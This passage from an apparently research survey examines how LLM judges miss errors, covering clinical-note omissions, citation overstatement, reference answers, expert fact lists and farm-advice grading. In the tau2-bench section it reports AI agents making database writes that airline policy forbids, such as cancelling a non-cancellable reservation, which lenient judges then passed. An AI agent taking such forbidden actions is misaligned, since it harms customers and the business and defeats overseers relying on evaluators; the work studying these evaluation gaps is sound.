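A Gemini-family judge showed the same gap between added statements and omissions, although one version caught about a fifth of the omissions while flagging under 4% of clean notes. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model. Human reviewers may also be less prone to it than LLM judges. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, but the different task makes the comparison loose.

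Some obvious changes to the prompt did little to help. The prompt for the company's production judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors, but deleting it slightly lowered detection, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of clean notes. An automated search for better prompts, at the settings used, found no improvement that carried over to new notes.

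### What restored detection

Detection improved when the judge no longer had to answer an open question about what was missing. In the first redesign, a model lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. This design caught 24.6% of the omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones.

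The other redesign uses a prompt from the automated prompt search that instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The standard settings left the judge no room to do this, and it flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean notes. When given room to reason, the judge caught 36.9% of the omissions with the same prompt, including 58.9% of the critical ones. This redesign costs about a tenth as much per note as the first if each consultation has one note, but it returns only a score. The first also identifies the missing fact.

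Fox and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from the list of facts and how much from checking each fact separately. On a held-out set of notes, an ordinary judge scored the note with an omission below its twin 57% of the time. Giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. Extra reasoning without a list also helped, but less than the separate checks, raising the ordinary judge's figure to 67%.

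These are improvements on a low base, and neither redesign could deal with facts that were removed from one place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The first flagged none of the 57 notes with such a restatement, and the second flagged 4. These notes are arguably still deficient, because the restatement was nearly always under a different heading, and a doctor who looked only where the fact belonged would miss it. The first redesign also got worse at spotting added or altered statements because it only looks for expected facts, so it needs a second judge to catch them.

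The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the first redesign flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which an earlier check had found no omissions. The second redesign flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier check missed. After Fox and colleagues reset its threshold on the real notes, the second redesign caught 32% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

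Clinicians agreed fairly well with the severity grades that language models assigned using a written rubric. A physician among the authors graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, and gave the same grade for 14 and was one grade away on the other six. An independent clinician applied the rubric to 12 findings from real notes, and gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on three. Agreement was poorer on the grades that decide whether the first redesign flags a note. Of ten facts that the redesign had graded as critical and reported missing, the physician called only one critical at first, and six after reviewing the context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, so a "critical" flag from this system probably means something closer to "important".

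The study's main weakness is that nobody outside it has confirmed that a clinician would call omitting the deleted facts a documentation failure. The result for added and altered statements has better support, because the best of the eight judges also did well on errors that physicians had labelled independently.

### Forbidden database writes

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied errors that AI agents made on their own rather than planted errors. The agents handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which each task has a known correct result. The database log records exactly what each agent changed, so the errors can be identified without interpreting the conversation.

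In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent does so even though the airline's policy doesn't allow it. The conversation ends politely, and the LLM judge passes the episode. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, fails it because the final state of the database differs from the correct one. In 60 of 540 episodes run without extra safeguards, agents changed data when they should have changed nothing.

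The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcripts of 2,160 episodes, including the agent's calls to the database. It agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed just 17 that native scoring passed. Having the same judge grade the episodes again would not have revealed the problem, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice.

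Native scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. They confirmed that 11 contained a forbidden write, meaning a database change that the policy did not allow, and found that 55 were fully correct. The table shows how several judges did on these episodes when they saw the full transcripts.

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
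|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change happened. It caught all 11 forbidden writes, but this result somewhat overstates its ability, because someone has to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, which nearly gives the rule the answer for this type of error. The rule also cannot detect when a change was called for but had the wrong content. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing data was wrong in some way.

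The weaker judges, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, passed nearly every forbidden write with or without the policy document. The stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught all 11 when it had the document, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Some of those failures may have occurred because the judge penalized missteps that the agent corrected before the end of the conversation, which the two human graders had agreed to forgive. Even after the graders settled on that rule, their agreement on policy compliance was low, with a kappa of 0.31.

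The sample is also very small. With only 11 cases, a judge that passes 6 could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. The result for the weaker judges is more certain, and it matches their leniency across the 2,160 episodes.

### Overstated claims and loose citations

Chen and colleagues tested smaller errors by editing scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence. For the claim "The method may improve performance in this basin", an edit could widen the scope to all basins or increase the certainty by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Three people judged whether the edited claim went too far, without knowing which version was the edit. Control edits changed only format, tone or word order.

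Chen and colleagues had seven judges score the claims, and set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of these, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of them. The judges changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3%) than when it made the claim more certain (26.2%), and least often when it removed a hedge such as "may" (21.0%). Most of the seven were small or fast models, so stronger ones may do better.

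For the controls, the researchers first tried to pad sentences without changing their meaning, but they added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that the original did not. Even after the researchers removed these phrases, the annotators could not agree on whether some longer versions claimed more. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit that made sentences longer, so the experiment does not show whether length by itself changes a verdict.

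In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on citations. They used 198 pairs of claims, each pair matched to one source passage that supports one claim, while the other goes slightly too far. For example, a passage might estimate that each Ebola patient infects around 1.5 to 2.0 people, while the overstated claim says 2.0. Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed how well the passage supported each claim.

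In 47.2% of cases, the judges scored the overstated claim at least as high as the accurate one. Ties count as failures, and the judges had only a few labels to choose from, so this does not mean that they preferred the overstatement half the time. The figure fell to 24.5% when the prompt asked specifically whether the passage was strong enough for the claim, and it fell just as far without a list of the kinds of overstatement to look for. With a prompt containing irrelevant criteria, the figure was 50.9%, so the improvement did not come just from a longer or more detailed prompt.

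A related problem in law is a citation that names a real case but points to a page that does not support the claim. A database lookup would miss this error because it would show only that the case exists. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations by replacing the case or changing only the page number. When models missed a wrong page, it was because the case dealt with the right topic. Telling them to check the cited page made them catch more of the errors, but also reject more correct citations.

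Automatic scores that don't use a language model can also miss omissions. In *TRACE*, a benchmark of travel recommendations, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a grounding score that matches quotations in an answer against customer reviews. They report that the plain version doesn't penalize answers without citations, because it checks only the quotations present. Their corrected version multiplies the score by a factor that falls towards zero when an answer has hardly any citations. On this version, a system that almost never cited reviews scored 0.008 out of 1.

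The corrected score still rewards quotations that prove little. Some simple retrieval systems scored up to 0.86 by pasting in text from reviews, but they scored only 0.11 to 0.19 when a separate model checked whether the reviews supported what the systems said. TRACE is therefore evidence that a system can get a high grounding score even when the reviews only weakly support its claims. Because the grounding score came from text matching, this finding doesn't apply directly to LLM judges.

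### Why errors go unpenalised

Researchers have proposed four explanations for these results, and more than one can apply to the same error.

The simplest explanation for a missed factual error is that the judge does not know the fact. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with claims about invented people, whom no model could have learned about in training. The judges accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates and relied mainly on the news reports in the prompt. When the number of identical reports rose from one to three, acceptance of false claims rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Both models can run on a local computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at telling copies from separate reports. Shah and colleagues also found that judges relied on an incomplete record when checking for replaced documents.

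But a judge that lacks knowledge is not always lenient. With no report in the prompt, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims about invented people. A judge checking a single claim may treat an unknown name as a reason for doubt, while a judge grading a whole legal ruling may never consider the name separately. This would help explain why GPT-4o passed invented articles of Polish law. If lack of knowledge does cause leniency, a judge should also grade best on questions it could have answered itself.

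Giving judges the missing knowledge is not always enough for them to catch errors. The weaker judges in Im's study had the airline's policy and still approved writes that it prohibited, and the models in *GhostCite* made mistakes even though they could search online.

The explanation with the best experimental support is that judges check the text that is present and overlook what is missing. They can compare an added statement with the source, but an omission leaves them nothing to compare. Fox and colleagues point to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which language models saw an original document and an edited version side by side. The models found insertions well but did far worse on deletions. Marking where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance. A judge of clinical notes can't use such markers, because whoever inserted them would already need to know what was missing.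 A list of expected facts can serve the same purpose. If this explanation is right, checking each fact separately should help, and it does. The explanation doesn't account for missed false entities, which are present in the text.

Fluent style is a popular explanation for judges' leniency, but the evidence for it is less direct. Im's judge passed many episodes that ended politely, and the Polish examiners said that the AI-written rulings had looked convincing at first, but neither study varied the style while keeping the error the same. When Chen and colleagues changed only the tone of a claim, verdicts changed just 5% of the time. They also cite a large audit of 21 judges that found a negligible preference for longer answers. It is hard to say how much of the leniency comes from style until someone puts the same error into a polished answer and a clumsy one and compares how often the judge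 catches it.

The last explanation is that the judge detects the error but gives it little weight. The results of Wang and colleagues fit this. The judges ranked many more pairs correctly once the prompt made strength of evidence the main question, so they must have been able to detect the difference in those pairs. DeLucia and colleagues also found that some judges identified a missing item but treated it as minor.

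Averaging over all the facts in a note can hide the omission of an important one. In one test by Fox and colleagues, clean notes contained on average 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. A threshold on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the same verdicts, flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

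## Trials of reference answers, fact lists and search

If judges miss factual errors because they lack the facts, they should grade best on questions they can answer themselves, and supplying the facts should help most on questions they can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested both predictions in *No Free Labels* (2025).

### Finance questions with three kinds of reference

Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, each with a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The same financial professionals marked the answers to the finance questions. They could see the reference answer and failed an answer if any part of it was wrong.

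Five of the six models then acted as judges, grading the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the one written by a person. The judges had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and human graders for pass/fail verdicts, in the order no reference / own reference / human reference.

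| Judge | Questions the judge got right | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement on the questions a judge had got wrong was only slightly better than chance. A human reference raised kappa by about 0.5 or more on those questions and by 0.12 to 0.23 on the others. The pattern was the same in pairwise comparisons, where GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong and from 0.78 to 0.92 on those it had got right. The reference mattered more than the choice of judge, since the small Qwen model with a human reference could grade better than GPT-4o without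 one.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that judges without a reference answer agree well with experts only on questions the judges can answer. For pass/fail grading, even this overstates the agreement, because kappa on those questions was between 0.23 and 0.61. A judge that has the correct final answer may still miss a wrong step in the reasoning, and the human graders failed answers for such steps.

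The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The human graders used the same reference as the judge, which probably increased agreement between them. Krumdick and colleagues also dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed on "not sure", and a reference may help less on those. Newer, stronger judges would get fewer of these questions wrong, but a developer still couldn't tell which ones without an answer key.

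### Why a self-written reference repeats the judge's mistakes

One of the finance questions is about telephones leased for two years from April 1, 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, or $10,500 a year, and counts nine months of that, $7,875, as the expense for 2023.

Suppose a judge overlooks the April start and writes a reference answer with an expense of $10,500. Even if it compares answers with this reference correctly, it will pass any answer that makes the same mistake and fail the correct answer.

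GPT-4o got 32% of the finance questions wrong, so many of the reference answers it wrote were probably wrong too. On the questions it got wrong, using its own reference lowered its agreement with human experts in pairwise comparisons from a kappa of 0.30 to 0.16. The judges also passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models', and the difference was largest when they had no reference or a self-written one.

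MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of these answers, and rewrote those 15 before running the experiment.

A model can save experts some work by drafting references for them to check. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked almost as well as human references. The judges' average kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no references. When the model gets a question wrong, an expert still has to correct the draft or write a new one.

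### Overrated answers when there is no reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judge models tended to accept wrong answers when the prompt contained no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In experiments covering three languages, they first tested what the models knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared.

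A reversed verdict can be a correction or a new mistake. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the verdicts with human labels and found that the changes generally brought the judges into agreement with people. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references first, to find out how generous a judge is before using it without references.

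In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), six systems each answered 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Two small open models that judged the answers without the answer key could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Scores on a scale have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings bunched near the top. It attributes this to most answers looking strong when judged alone.

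### When the reference is wrong

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. If the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone with no connection to football. Each judge saw one answer that matched the reference and one that did not, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

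On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with random ones. The main error was rejecting answers that matched the replacement. With plausible replacements, accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, which is good evidence that the judges were relying on their own knowledge over the reference.

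Lee and colleagues say that all the judges share the weakness and that greater capacity does not remove it. Their results for GPT-5 don't fit this, because its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen 3 30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2% on the science questions, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Prompting helped GPT-4o less. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced its loss on those questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

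Other experiments found that judges followed wrong references. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studied the values that AI agents pass to software tools. When the researchers changed only the value named in the reference, four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often on two benchmarks, and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit finance and mathematics references to look sound but reach a wrong result. Average kappa with the human graders was 0.21 with these references, compared with 0.46 without any reference, because judges marked correct answers wrong. An unrelated reference did not cause such a drop.

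The difference probably depends on how strongly the judge's training favors an answer other than the reference. Models learn school science thoroughly in training, but training gives them no expectation about a value in somebody's records. Lee and colleagues also found larger losses when the replacement was a famous person and smaller ones on facts that change quickly. A judge is therefore most likely to follow a wrong reference when the error is plausible and the field was barely covered in its training, which is also where it most needs a reference.

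A judge is sometimes right to ignore a reference. Krumdick and colleagues observed a judge identify a reference as wrong and pass the correct answer. But if an agronomist's reference names a weedkiller approved last month, a judge that relies on its older training data could wrongly fail an answer that names the same weedkiller.

### Several good answers and incomplete references

References work best when a question has one correct answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which are designed to give quick verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with one objectively correct answer each, a reference brought 11 of the 14 to between 90% and 93% accuracy, statistically indistinguishable from the much larger Claude Opus. But on a test of following precise instructions, one of the models, Kev-4B, chose correctly 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.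 Many different texts can satisfy the same instruction, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence that an answer is worse.

For summaries and other answers based on a document, developers can give the judge the document instead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the cost could not be estimated from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. With the passages in its prompt, the judge pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

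Giving three judges the source text raised their balanced accuracy on a benchmark of such cases from 57–59% to 78–80%. The most expensive judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. On news summaries, though, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A judge may treat a detail as an error because the reference summary leaves it out, even when the article supports it.

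References can be incomplete even for short factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that a judge with references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. The researchers also tested judges on 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

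They advise trusting a match with the reference and looking up facts when there is no match. This suits short answers, but a long answer can match the reference and still contain an invented term, as in the Polish medical exams. The opposite problem occurred in the Korean fire-safety study, where a terse official reply led a judge to fail more specific answers.

### Checking claims against facts from agronomists

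A more thorough method splits the answer into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green, which runs the chatbot Farmer.Chat, does this for farming advice in Bihar, India.

Agricultural experts first correct errors in chatbot answers to real farmers' questions and add local details such as approved pesticides and planting dates. A language model then splits each corrected answer into facts, for example that rice needs a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. It merges duplicates and flags contradictions, and serious ones go back to an expert. The 11,966 corrected answers yielded 110,723 facts, called "Golden Facts", or about nine per answer.

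To grade a new answer, the evaluation system, DG-Eval, splits it into facts in the same way and compares the two lists:

recall = expert facts that the answer contains / all expert facts

precision = facts in the answer that match expert facts / all facts in the answer

Low recall indicates omissions, and low precision indicates claims the experts did not make. A separate check covers contradictions, such as a different dose or "do" in place of "do not".

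Suppose the experts listed five facts for the question about weeds in winter wheat, and the chatbot's answer makes four claims, three of which match. Recall is 60% and precision is 75%. If the fourth claim recommends Tarlovex 200, a false entity, it lowers precision, as it should. But a real, approved weedkiller that the experts had not listed would lower precision by the same amount. Precision therefore measures agreement with the list, and unmatched claims still have to be checked by a person or against a product register to establish whether they are false.

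A model can also achieve high precision by giving few facts. The small model Llama 3 8B reached 94% precision but 13% recall because it gave very few facts per answer. Singh and colleagues care more about recall, since leaving out a dose or a safety precaution can be worse for a farmer than including a slightly imprecise recommendation.

The best evidence for the expert list comes from a comparison with FActScore, a method that checks facts against Wikipedia. Digital Green trained GPT-4o Mini on its expert facts and scored it with DG-Eval, which uses the expert list. Training raised the model's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 37% to 52%, but lowered its FActScore from 0.72 to 0.68. In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the trained model's answers on 203 of 308 questions, which agrees with DG-Eval's ranking but not FActScore's.

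This comparison covers only one pair of models, and one of them was trained on the same kind of fact list that DG-Eval uses for grading. The agronomists also chose which answer was better overall, so their preference does not confirm the verdicts on individual facts.

### Missed clinical synonyms

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, checked an LLM judge's verdicts on individual facts against doctors' judgments. They asked AI agents medical questions that Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical studies, had already answered. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, classified each fact in an agent's conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. It also checked whether the agent's conclusion covered each fact in the review's conclusion.

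Two doctors labelled 129 facts for the first task and 119 for the second, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. The judge matched the final labels on 83% and 90% of the facts. Its average kappa with the individual doctors was 0.51 on the first task and 0.70 on the second, while the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.52 and 0.66. The judge's figures are slightly inflated because Jung and colleagues used the same labelled facts to pick the best of many combinations of model, prompt and settings.

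One of the judge's two common errors was failing to recognise that different medical terms meant the same thing in context. In one case, an agent wrote that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The review found no benefit for the common cold or for persisting acute purulent rhinitis, and measured "lack of cure or persistence of symptoms". Both doctors considered the claim supported. The judge quoted the right passage but rejected the claim because the review did not mention rhinosinusitis or symptom duration.

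The judge was too literal in deciding whether two statements matched. It already had the relevant knowledge in its prompt, so more text from the review might not have helped. More reasoning did not help, since GPT-5.4 mini did best on both tasks with reasoning switched off. The strictness is partly justified, because rhinitis and rhinosinusitis are not always interchangeable, and a judge that treated all related terms as equal would accept real errors.

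The other common error involved ambiguous wording. For example, the doctors disagreed about a claim that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide" benefits. One accepted it because the wording was cautious, while the other doctor and the judge required explicit support in the text.

Errors like these make agents look worse than they are. To check the whole method, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, which scored 0.95 out of 1. The method therefore recognises a correct conclusion in its original wording, but the test did not measure how often a correct conclusion loses points when it is worded differently.

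### Judges with web search

Search could spare experts the work of writing references. Usually, a system splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and asks the judge whether the results support it. Singh and colleagues report that SAFE, an early system of this kind, agreed with human annotators on 72% of facts at a twentieth of the cost. They chose a fact list from experts instead of search because much specialist farming knowledge is not on the public web.

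In *PanCanBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each use web search to check every claim about pancreatic cancer, and the benchmark records an error only if both find one. This reduces false alarms but misses every error that only one judge finds. If each judge caught 70% of the errors and their misses were independent, the benchmark would record only 49% of the errors.

Access to search does not by itself ensure a good check, as the results in *GhostCite* showed. The quality of the check also depends on which documents the search retrieves. Kumar and colleagues found that hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors judges found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving judges a plausible but wrong document was much worse, raising false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

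A judge that searches for an invented product, such as Tarlovex 200, has to rely on finding no record of it. If the judge searched a complete official register, the missing record is strong evidence that the product is not approved. It is weaker evidence if the judge searched the open web, because a real product sold in one region may not have a web page. Search is therefore likely to work best where a complete, authoritative database exists. Some cases will remain unsettled even then, and one way to handle them is to let the judge abstain as well as search.

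### The cost of keeping references correct

Writing and checking each finance question and its reference took about an hour, or 160 hours for the whole set. The doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues needed about six minutes per fact, so labelling 248 facts took each of them about 25 hours. The same reference can be used to grade any number of models, but a developer who wants to grade answers to new user questions every day can't have an expert write a reference for each one.

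References also go out of date. Cochrane revisits the evidence for its reviews every two years, and Jung and colleagues add new reviews to their benchmark every month. In law and technical standards, an LLM judge may need a record of amendments, which can be incomplete. Facts may also vary by place. Digital Green's experts give different advice on rice pests in Bihar and in western Kenya because the pests and the pesticide rules differ.

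Some advice is hard to put in a fixed list. In Digital Green's tests, the trained GPT-4o Mini had an average F1 of 61% on irrigation but 45% on harvest timing, and 23% on harvest timing for vegetables. Singh and colleagues point out that the right harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market. If the list contains one date and the farmer's crop ripens on another, a correct answer will fail to match. The model also had fewer training examples for vegetables, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the problem comes from the list.

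## Comparisons and experiments on season, place and date

An agronomist who grades advice about a harvest date knows the facts that decide it, such as the crop variety and this year's weather, or asks for them. If an LLM judge grades the same advice without taking these facts into account, it may not have received them, may have received them but not used them, or may have received wrong ones, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

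The developer may have left the facts it needs out of the judge's prompt. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In its example, a farmer in Kenya's Embu County asks when to plant beans, and the service looks up the weather forecast and a planting calendar to answer. A judge given only the question and the answer cannot check this advice, so the developer has to give it the forecast and the calendar too.

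A judge can also fail to use facts it has been given. Its prompt may include the fact that a question about winter wheat was asked in October, yet the judge may still approve advice that only suits spring. More background would not help. The developer needs to give the judge a more specific instruction, such as a separate question about timing, or use a better judge.

Wrong facts are harder to notice. Collis and colleagues report that speech software mistranscribed one Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom", translation software turned the result into "mosquitoes", and the farmer got an irrelevant answer. A judge that graded from the same translation could pass advice about mosquitoes and fail advice about mushrooms. Telling this judge to follow the question more closely would make its verdicts worse, so somebody has to correct the transcript instead.

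A developer can read the prompt to see whether it includes a fact. To test whether the judge uses that fact, the developer can change only that fact and see whether the verdict changes.

### Advice on farming and natural hazards

Mistakes about season and place are common in AI-written farm advice. For *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), ten advanced graduate students in agronomy reviewed 200 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1. The questions included details such as the US state, the soil, recent weather or the planting time. The reviewers spent 30 to 60 minutes on each answer and marked 57 as incorrect.

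Bad timing or the wrong order of work made up 8.9% of the error patterns in their comments, and misunderstandings of the crop's life cycle or region made up 10.3%. Another 13.9% were fertiliser or pesticide recommendations made without a soil test, and 11.6% were assumptions that should have been checked with the farmer. Together, these four patterns made up about 45%.

An LLM judge seems to have missed at least half of the incorrect answers. Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 filter the full set of 51,800 answers, using a rubric they had developed from the reviewers' comments. It removed about 13.5% of them, although the reviewers had found 28.5% of their sample incorrect. Even if every removed answer was incorrect, that is less than half of the number expected from the sample. Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the remaining answers are wrong. These totals don't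 show whether the judge missed errors of season and place more often than other errors.

The same researchers built AgReason, a benchmark of 100 such questions with reference answers that the experts refined. The reference supplies the local knowledge the judge needs. The judge compares each answer with the reference statement by statement and passes it if its F1 is at least 0.8. The experts chose this threshold because they consistently found answers above it complete and satisfactory. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed on 36% of the questions.

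Such a score can still hide a serious mistake about the season. Suppose an answer contains nine of the ten facts in the reference, plus one statement that puts the spraying in the wrong month. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9 under the standard formula, so it passes, though an agronomist might fail it for the wrong month alone.

Collis and colleagues compared an LLM judge directly with agronomists. Agronomists in Kenya and India compiled 114 questions with reference answers and rated several models' responses for correctness, relevance and three other qualities. The judge's average ratings were similar to theirs, though sometimes slightly lower, but its ratings of the responses correlated with theirs only at a low to medium level.

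The averages are weak evidence of agreement, because a judge that gave every response the same high score could match them. The correlations may understate how good the judge is, because the agronomists rated all the models very highly, with no significant differences between them. That leaves little variation for a judge to track. Collis and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for experts in a broad assessment but not for finer distinctions between models. If the models vary more in quality, the low correlations are a reason for caution even about the broad assessment.

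They also found it hard to write non-trivial questions that have one correct answer in every context. The right advice often depends on what grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer has already applied, and which supplies the farmer can find and afford. If a question leaves out these facts, neither the judge nor the agronomist has them, and the agronomist may assume a typical local farm. In a survey of over 800 farmers who used the services, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed unavailable supplies or a lack of money. Farmers can therefore be unable to use advice that both the judge and the agronomist would approve.

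In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write rice-growing recommendations from data on 28 fields of one farm in Fukushima, Japan, and then revise them ten times. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. Both groups received the same description of the farm's location, rice varieties, soil, weather and management. One criterion was contextual relevance, meaning whether the advice suited these conditions.

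The language models gave higher scores than the scientists did on every criterion, but the gap was smallest on contextual relevance, at 1.42 points, compared with 2.27 on clarity. The two groups also ranked the versions similarly on contextual relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.81. With a description of the farm, the judges were not especially weak at assessing fit with local conditions. But the test was easy, because all 11 versions were for the same farm and none was deliberately wrong for its region or season. The judges may also have responded to each version's general quality, since quality on several criteria rose and fell together.

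Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that a panel of LLM judges can identify the best version despite its inflated scores, because it largely preserves the experts' ranking. The panel did come close, with its average score peaking at the fourth revision and the scientists' at the third. Over all ten revisions, however, the scientists' average fell from 3.68 to 2.64 while the panel's rose from 4.78 to 5.18, so the two groups disagreed about whether the advice had improved.

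The later versions contained more and more economic reasoning, although the farm data included no prices or costs. Both groups, including the experts, gave these versions higher marks for considering costs. That criterion covered only whether the advice addressed economic factors, not whether the data supported it.

*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study of natural hazards, tested judges on details of time and place. Its questions are about the risks that hazards such as wildfires and floods pose to infrastructure in particular US counties. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B checked whether a set of research abstracts supported the hazard, location, timeline and intensity given in an answer. Ten people did the same for 50 answers, with two people checking each answer. Each could choose "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The table shows how often the labels matched.

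| Raters compared | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92% | 86% | 52% | 78% |
| Person and GPT-4o | 88% | 77% | 45% | 75% |
| Person and Qwen3-8B | 88% | 73% | 40% | 59% |

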